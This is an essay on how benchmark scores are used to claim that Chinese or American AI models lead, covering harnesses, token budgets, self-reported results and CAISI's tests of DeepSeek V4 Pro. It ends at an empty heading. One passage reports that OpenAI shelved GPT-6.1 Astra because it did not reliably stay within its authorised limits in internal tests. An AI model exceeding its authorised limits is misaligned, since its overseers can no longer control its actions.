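# Judging whether one country's AI models lead another's, and how such claims feed the idea of an AI race

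## Benchmarks, frontier models and claims that one country leads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside organisations run their own tests. Officials, investors and journalists also use these scores to draw conclusions about countries, such as that American models lead Chinese ones by a certain number of months, or that China has caught up. They nearly always compare the United States and China, because most of the highest-scoring models come from one or the other.

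Assessments of the American lead published in 2026 differed widely. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), put the lead at 2.7 percent in March. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3, and Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* that the lead was gone.

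A percentage, a number of months and a headline are different kinds of statement, so it isn't obvious how far they contradict one another. Because they all rest on test scores, it helps to know how an evaluator gets from a question to a score.

### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest current benchmarks. It has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer choices. Every evaluator uses the same questions and answers but decides nearly everything else about how to run the test, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* sets out in detail.

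To test a model on a multiple-choice chemistry question, the evaluator's software first puts the question into a prompt template, which is standard text with instructions for the model. The template in one of OpenAI's public testing programs requires step-by-step reasoning and a last line consisting of the word "Answer" and a letter from A to D. Other programs word the instruction differently, and two of them leave out the reasoning step. The software also sets options such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The default temperature ranges from 0 to 1 in the public programs that Epoch AI compared. All this software around the model, with its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts, is the harness, which many evaluators call a scaffold. For a multiple-choice question, the harness does little more than send the prompt and collect the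 reply.

Most recent models write out their working at length before they answer. Evaluators can usually adjust this "reasoning effort", and more of it generally improves results but costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and produce during a task. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) This limit can matter even on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to run that test properly, and Epoch AI found that some companies that rent out access to the model allow fewer. If the model reaches the limit before it finishes its working, there is no answer to grade.

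The reply then goes to a grader. For GPQA Diamond, this is a few lines of code that search the reply for a letter and give one point if it matches the answer key and none if it doesn't. In Epoch AI's own runs, a reply in the wrong format scores zero even if the answer is correct. Under this rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

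The last step is an average. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Epoch AI puts most models through the whole of GPQA Diamond 16 times. That makes 198 × 16 = 3,168 graded answers. Suppose 2,851 of them are correct:

score = correct answers ÷ (questions × runs) = 2,851 ÷ 3,168 ≈ 90 percent

In a single run each question is worth about half a percentage point.

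That 90 percent can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on these 198 questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually mean the second, because they want to know how well the model would answer questions outside the test. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the 198 questions are only a sample of that population.

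Benchmarks for longer work follow the same steps, but the harness does far more. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. The model works as an agent, using tools the harness provides to do things like open files and run programs. The harness returns the results to the model in a loop until it finishes or the budget runs out. The grader then runs tests on the repaired program. CAISI set a budget of 500,000 tokens, by its own weighted count, for SWE-bench Verified, and a million for two benchmarks it had built itself. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed the SWE-bench Verified result by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A score on this kind of benchmark therefore depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model.

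Some tasks have no answer key. To grade an essay or a research plan, an evaluator can write a rubric and have a second language model apply it. The International Network advises checking the model's grades against those of human graders on a sample. On Arena, a public website, visitors instead vote for the output they prefer from competing models, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford's 2.7 percent is the difference between the highest American and the highest Chinese rating on Arena.

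### The terms these claims use

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. Models lose this status quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but by August 2025 GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored well above it on Epoch AI's capability index, which estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks.

Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on cloud processors it chose. People can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading American ones are closed, but both countries have exceptions. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen3-Max and has not released the weights, while OpenAI's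 gpt-oss-120b is free to download.

A self-reported result is a score that a model's developer measured and published. Epoch AI collects these scores from release papers, blog posts and documentation, and presents them alongside results from its own evaluations.

A held-out test uses unpublished tasks, which models are unlikely to have trained on. Evaluators want such tests because a model can score well from something close to memory if its training data included the tasks or their answers, a problem called contamination. CAISI used two held-out tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language. The other was a part of the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 that its makers call "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

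Lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other matching it. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so by this measure the Chinese model was about eight months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### Who makes the models and who measures them

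The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). Llama was for some years the best-known family of American open-weight models. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), and ByteDance (Doubao). Other countries also have developers, such as Mistral AI in France. A model's nationality can be unclear. For example, Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

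The figures in public debate come mostly from these sources:

- The developers themselves, who publish self-reported results with each new model.
- CAISI, which belongs to NIST and through it to the US Department of Commerce, and which tests both American and Chinese models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that has tested Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind.
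- Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs some benchmarks itself, collects the results of others and combines them in its index.
- Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index ranks models by their results across a wide range of benchmarks, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.
- Arena, with its ratings from human votes.
- Stanford's institute, which describes the AI Index as an independent initiative in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) and which took its comparison of the two countries from Arena.

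Financial analysts have also estimated the gap between US and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 3 percent in October 2026, based on another public ranking, LiveBench, as The Business Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

### Why the answer matters, and to whom

The size of any US lead over China bears on the US government's decision about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes this argument and reports hearing a version of it from several people in Washington, none of whom could say how large a lead would be enough.

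The US government also has to decide how tightly to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. A narrow gap raises doubts about whether the existing export controls work, as The Business Times inferred from the 3 percent figure. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's, on an industrial scale. Some of the people Qian spoke to wanted stricter measures against distillation so that the American lead would grow.

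Investors care who leads because they are paying for the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars in stock-market debuts in the autumn of 2026, and superior capability was a large part of what they had to offer. Axios wrote in July that a Chinese model of nearly equal quality at a lower price puts pressure on what American developers can charge and on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Ordinary buyers of AI also have money at stake, though less of it. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports.

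Developers have the most direct interest in these claims, but the same claim doesn't always serve them. An American company wants customers to believe that its models are well ahead, but it may want Washington to believe that the Chinese are close behind if it hopes for tighter controls on its rivals or lighter rules for itself. Amodei makes his argument about the lead as the head of a company that competes with Chinese developers. A Chinese developer gains customers from a report that its models match American ones, though the same report may bring it more scrutiny from American regulators.

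Public bodies can also have a stake in these comparisons. CAISI is part of the department that writes the rules on chip exports. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, listed possible risks to US national security among its headline findings, along with the test results. CAISI has also said that its draft guidance on benchmarks draws on its work with leading American AI organisations. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Secretary of Commerce that one head of CAISI had lost the post after four days and that the next had resigned after three months. Epoch AI is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, but it has also taken commissioned work for some of its benchmarking projects.

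Newspapers pick the figures that suit their readers or their owners. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, described a gap of about 3 percent as the smallest on record and credited the progress to a growing group of Chinese developers.

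## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

To check the claim that "China has caught up", a reader has to specify which models are being compared, on which ability and on what date, how much money or text the models may use, and whether the gap is measured in score or in months. Each of these choices can change the answer, so the claim can be true of one pair of models on one test and false of another pair on the same day.

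### Which models

Comparing the two countries means comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one, whoever made them. The best Chinese model changes often. CAISI judged it to be Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, and by July it was Kimi K3. Someone who tests only DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, could miss a change in the country's position. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Google was already behind China on Artificial Analysis's index in July, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead. A claim that a Chinese model has passed "an American rival" can therefore be true while the best American model is still ahead.

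A comparison between open-weight and closed models often involves the same models as one between China and the United States, but it can give a different answer. In the list behind Epoch AI's analysis of open-weight models in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored highest among both the open models and the Chinese ones, with about 152 points on the capability index. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus was less than three points lower. If a closed Chinese model overtook Kimi K2.6, China could gain on the United States even if open models did not improve. Open models would also gain without any gain for China if an American company released the weights of a very strong model.

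The two comparisons have given quite different figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, while open models lagged by an average of three months over nearly the same period. Part of the difference probably comes from American open-weight models such as Llama, which counted as open but not as Chinese. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

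The measured lag also depends on how catching up is defined. In its comparison of countries, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. In its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

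The narrowest comparison is between two named models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that on 70 tests of specific cyber skills, UK AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier.

People tend to broaden results like this as they repeat them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In November, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch AI report for a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This seems to be the same finding. If so, the article turned a result about the cyber skills of open and closed models into a claim about the general ability of two specific models, then used that claim as evidence that China was falling behind the West.

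### Which ability, and at what cost

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI tested both, and the gap between them depended heavily on the subject:

| Ability | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
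| Rewriting programs in another language | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Cyberattack challenges | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

This evidence suggests China had caught up in competition mathematics but was far behind at hacking, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from part of the test.

An overall figure depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, while Artificial Analysis gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58 percent of the weight in its index, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The gap also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind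 on private ones.

Some people judge who is ahead by adoption rather than test scores. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Michael Horowitz argues that adoption is the most important contest, and that a cheap second-best model can do very well in it. That view is reasonable, but checking who leads in adoption takes data on downloads and use.

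Cost can reverse the answer to which country leads, even when the models are equally able. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, reports an experiment in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked fully. Among the American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and OpenAI's budget model GPT 5.6 Luna cost $4.35. Among the Chinese models, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08. A buyer with $12 could have paid for Kimi K3's site but not Fable 5's, though $5 would have been enough for a site from either country.

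The claim that Chinese models are cheaper can be checked only against a named American model. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered close enough in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

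Unlike an equal limit on money, an equal limit on tokens puts a model that writes out longer working at a disadvantage even if its tokens are cheap. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each model had up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but it might do better with more tokens.

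### At what date, and in what unit

A comparison of two countries' models that was defensible in July needed checking again by the autumn. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot released it, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November the leading Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

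Figures in different units are hard to compare. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of the gap as 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. By October the estimate had fallen to 3 percent. Seven weeks later, the 18-point difference appeared on Artificial Analysis's index, which had recently changed its method. The two sources use different tests, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the gap had grown.

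A small percentage gap also makes two models seem tied. Caixin Global (2026) described the 2.7 percent gap that Stanford reported as near parity, but that gap is in Arena ratings and doesn't mean that the Chinese model completed 2.7 percent fewer tasks.

A gap in months can be measured backward or forward. The usual measure is how long ago an American model reached the level a Chinese model has now, which scaling01 put at about five months for Kimi K3. The forward measure is how long Chinese models will need to reach the level American ones have now. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scaling01's central estimates ranged from about nine to 11 months after the announcement. This forecast is much less certain than the backward measure, but it may be closer to what people mean when they ask how much time the United States has.

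### Models that have not been released

Most comparisons date a model from its public release, which favours whichever side releases sooner. Suppose an American and a Chinese company finish equally good models on 1 January. The Chinese company releases its model on 1 February, and the American company releases its model on 1 May, after more testing. China is three months ahead by release date, though neither company was ahead in development.

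Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of such a delay. According to scaling01, who cites Anthropic's documentation, the company's employees could use it from 24 February 2026. scaling01 isn't certain that this was the same version. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested an early version in March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, was released to the public in June, about three and a half months after employees first had access to Mythos Preview.

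The best American model released by March, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about 158 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models, scored about 148. Scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161, so counting it would widen the American lead that month from about ten points to 13. But this includes an unreleased model only on the American side. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152, on 20 April, and may well have been running some version of it internally in March.

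It is harder to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts towards the American lead. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison of products would exclude it because customers can't buy it. Someone worried about what AI companies can do in private would want to include it, although a model that oversteps its instructions may be less useful even to its owner.

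The measured gap can also shrink without any progress in China if American companies keep their new models in-house. The best public American models then stay the same while Chinese releases catch up to them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the true gap would probably stay the same or might widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

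The evidence on how far internal models are ahead of released ones is weak. ChinaTalk's author adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate, reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, but presents this as a personal estimate. Scaling01 suggests more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month. Epoch AI says unreleased models may make its estimate of the open-closed gap too low, but doesn't say by how much.

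There is even less evidence for China. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), an article on a productivity website, claimed in early April that several developers were withholding models they had announced, including GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6. But according to Epoch AI's list, Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and Alibaba was already selling access to a version of Qwen 3.6 on 31 March. At least some of this "withholding" lasted only days, or meant that a company kept the weights private while customers used the model. Two extra months for the United States is a plausible guess, but it rests on very few dated cases, the best of which is American.

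Even a released model may exist in more than one form. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, so the model's release date depends on whether the comparison is between countries or between open and closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap might have been smaller in a comparison of what an ordinary user could do with each model.

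### Being ahead, staying ahead and moving faster

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and one strong Chinese release doesn't undo a lead held over that time. The size of the lead has varied a great deal, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, such as models that reason at length or work as agents, and then the others work out how it was done and close the gap. If this is right, a measurement taken late in a cycle will make the followers look as if they are about to overtake.

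How fast a country is progressing is a separate question from whether it is ahead. A country that stays seven months behind is progressing at the same pace as the leader. Qian complains that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people have kept describing China as catching up. Both could be true, because a country can be behind and progressing faster, but showing that it is catching up requires measurements from several dates.

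Such measurements lead to different conclusions. The Decoder took CAISI's chart to show a widening gap, while CAISI itself wrote only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. By scaling01's estimates, Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027 but never on Epoch AI's. Including unreleased models also changes the results. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index with Mythos Preview included, but 18 without it, not far above Z.ai's 16.

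### One headline as three claims

The Axios headline from July, "China just erased America's AI lead", sits above an article with narrower facts in it, including a warning that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems. The headline could stand for any of these claims:

1. In the week of its release, Kimi K3 beat every released American model in Arena's front-end coding test. Axios's report supports this, at least for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
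2. In mid-July 2026, the best released Chinese model scored as high as the best released American model on Epoch AI's index. Scaling01's preliminary calculation says no, by four to five months.
3. In mid-July 2026, the best model inside any Chinese company, released or not, was as capable as the best model inside any American one. Nobody had published the evidence needed to answer this.

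## Checking the results a developer reports about its own model

A developer's own scores are often the only ones available on the day it releases a model. Even accurate scores can mislead, because the developer chooses the tests, the rival models and the settings. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is useful to check because it describes many of the company's settings and because CAISI published its own tests of V4 Pro about a week after the release.

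### Which tests, and against which rivals

The main table in *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4 Pro with three American models and two Chinese ones on 22 tests. V4 Pro has the best score on only three: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; a rating based on contests from the programming site Codeforces; and Apex Shortlist, a set of hard mathematics problems. Two of these comparisons are incomplete, because the table has no LiveCodeBench score for GPT-5.4 and no Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek assembled the Codeforces test itself from 114 problems in 14 contests.

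DeepSeek says some scores are blank because the services for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were too busy to answer its queries, and because GPT-5.4's service failed on many queries with very long documents. These are ordinary problems, but "best" in a row with blanks only means best among the models with a score.

A test that is missing from the table is harder to notice. DeepSeek's table has no tests of hacking or abstract visual reasoning, two of the areas where CAISI found V4 Pro furthest behind. This doesn't show that DeepSeek ran such tests and hid the results, and it could not have run PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. But a reader who wants to know whether V4 Pro matches American models in general can list the abilities that matter and check which ones the table doesn't cover.

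The choice of rival models also needs checking. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old when V4 Pro came out. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only the day before, and Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so the comparison was reasonable when DeepSeek made it, but it was out of date by the time people read it.

DeepSeek also compared V4 Pro with different rivals on different tests. For Chinese writing it chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered the best outside model for that purpose, and V4 Pro won 62.7 percent of the comparisons on everyday writing tasks. On the hardest writing prompts, V4 Pro was compared with Claude Opus 4.5 and lost by 45.9 percent to 52.0. On DeepSeek's in-house coding test, V4 Pro solved 67 percent of the 30 tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 70 percent, a difference of one task.

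### Whether the settings match

Reasoning effort can change a score more than the choice of model does. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek's V4 Pro got 72.9 percent on GPQA Diamond and 31.7 percent on HMMT, a recent mathematics contest. At maximum effort it got 90.1 and 95.2 percent. DeepSeek's main table lists V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at "Max", GPT-5.4 at "xHigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "High". DeepSeek seems to have used a high setting for every model, but each company defines its own levels, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning.

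The prompt can differ too. DeepSeek usually asks models for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer on mathematics problems. When it ran V4 Pro at maximum effort, it used a longer prompt, also asking for a rigorous proof that the answer was right, "to elicit deeper reasoning". V4 Pro scored 90.2 percent on Apex Shortlist with this prompt, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.1. One effort level lower, with the usual prompt, it scored 85.5 and would have come third. DeepSeek doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the extra effort, so readers can't tell whether V4 Pro would have won with the same prompt as its rivals.

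A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Most of DeepSeek's figures are for one attempt, but developers sometimes count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Among the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, the programmer Simon Willison picks out 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

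1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 4, this gives 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2 percent. A developer whose model solves 70 percent of the tasks on the first attempt could therefore report 99.2 percent. That score looks far better than a rival model's 75 percent on a single attempt, although the rival model may be better.

Results on agent tasks also depend on the token budget and the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro on coding tasks in a harness it had developed itself, which gave the model two tools, up to 500 steps and a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) of up to 512,000 tokens. DeepSeek describes this setup for its own models and doesn't say whether it ran the American ones in the same harness.

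Even the computer the agent works on can affect the result. Anthropic engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and other resources. Under the strictest limits, a brief jump in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. According to *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a summary of this work on the blog gu-log, scores differed by as much as six points in extreme cases, and Anthropic advised scepticism about any gap below three points until the evaluator has documented and matched the setup.

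By that rule, DeepSeek's own Terminal-Bench figures don't establish an order among V4 Pro (67.9 percent), Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5) and Opus 4.6 (65.4). GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 percent, so its lead over V4 Pro is probably real. DeepSeek also reports a score of about 72 percent for V4 Pro on a "Verified" subset of the benchmark. Comparing that score with the other models' scores on the full test would give the wrong ranking.

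Setup affects scores less on simple question-and-answer tests, but it still matters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied between 74 and 80 percent depending on the configuration. That six-point range is larger than the 4.2-point gap in DeepSeek's table between V4 Pro (90.1 percent) and the leader on that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3 percent).

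### Whether anyone else got the same score

The most reliable way to check a developer's score is for someone else to run the test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on leading models released between 2023 and 2025. It found that most developers' figures were close to its own and that systematic exaggeration was rare.

When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a question-and-answer test, it got 90 percent, against the 90.1 percent DeepSeek reported. CAISI treated the match as evidence that it had set the model up correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the model as an agent repairing software, CAISI used a different harness and got 74 percent, against DeepSeek's 80.6. Neither result shows whether DeepSeek's choice of tests gives a fair picture of the model, which was the main question in CAISI's evaluation.

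### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May 2026. It ran nine benchmarks in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and followed DeepSeek's recommendations for settings such as temperature, the system prompt and maximum reasoning. It says it committed to the benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them by their results. Two of them, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, were held out.

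The table lists all nine tests, from the smallest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 to the largest:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | In DeepSeek's main table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | No |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | No |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | No |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | Yes |
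| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% | No |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | No |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% | No |

The gap to GPT-5.5 is seven points or less on six tests and at least 33 points on the other three. Those three tests account for most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 shows how selective reporting could mislead readers. V4 Pro was ahead by an average of 1.8 points on the five mathematics and science tests but behind by an average of 13 on the other four. A developer that published only the first five results could truthfully say that its model was slightly better than Opus 4.6. The choice of rival matters almost as much. On PortBench, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points and GPT-5.5 by 34.

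CAISI's combined score put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI read DeepSeek's own data as showing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

DeepSeek claimed less than that. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the model's performance on standard reasoning tests suggests it "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". V4 Pro did better on those tests than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations read the statement as a concession about the whole model, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reported it and commented that the gap "feels further". If the statement applies to the whole model, DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ by two to five months, not six.

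### The objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese rival to American models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Yet its evaluation includes results that favour DeepSeek, including V4 Pro's low cost and its lead over Opus 4.6 on four tests. UK AISI, a British government body, also found a gap, though a smaller one. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap that CAISI found, but it could have affected the size of that gap.

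CAISI's main defence is that it fixed the suite in advance, but outsiders can confirm only part of this. For descriptions of five of the tests, CAISI refers readers to its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so it chose those five before V4 Pro existed. The three tests with the largest gaps are not among them. CAISI may have chosen those three in advance too, but readers have to take its word for it. CAISI was also selective in presenting the results. Its chart shows the tests DeepSeek reported beside unreported tests on which V4 Pro lags, but omits the mathematics contests, which DeepSeek also hadn't reported and on which V4 Pro did well.

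CAISI built both PortBench and the cyber test, and outsiders can't run PortBench. Keeping tests private has a good purpose, but it makes mistakes hard to find. CAISI advises evaluators with private tests to share a representative subset of the tasks, or at least their configurations and how they checked for cheating. Its evaluation of V4 Pro gives the configurations but includes no sample tasks from PortBench and doesn't describe any check for cheating. CAISI says it will describe PortBench in depth later. This objection applies less to the ARC-AGI-2 result because that test belongs to an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. Even without CAISI's two tests, V4 Pro would be 33 points behind GPT-5.5 in abstract reasoning.

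The eight-month figure is more fragile because it depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. CAISI weighted the domains equally, and weighted the tests equally within each domain. For these nine tests, that gives a fifth of the total weight to the cyber test, a fifth to ARC-AGI-2 and a tenth to PortBench. Half the weight therefore falls on the three tests with large gaps, and 30 percent falls on tests CAISI built. Other, equally reasonable weights could give a shorter lag. V4 Pro's cyber score is also only an estimate.

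Another objection is that CAISI's token budget and harness may have put V4 Pro at a disadvantage. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and budget. Its score for V4 Pro was 6.6 points below the one in DeepSeek's table, while its score for Opus 4.6 was only 1.8 points below. CAISI says it controlled the budgets and the harness across all the benchmarks to make the models comparable. But the same conditions can suit one model better than another, and CAISI published no second run with a larger budget. The objection is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified, where the gap is small, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the 34-point gap on PortBench.

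The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. It covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had ruled out others partly on their price per token, a poor criterion because a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks both models solved, so the cost of failed attempts didn't count. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for input it had already stored and 23 percent less for output, so its advantage depends on the kind of work. The comparison is evidence about these two models on seven benchmarks, but weak evidence about whether Chinese models are cheaper than American ones.

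### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

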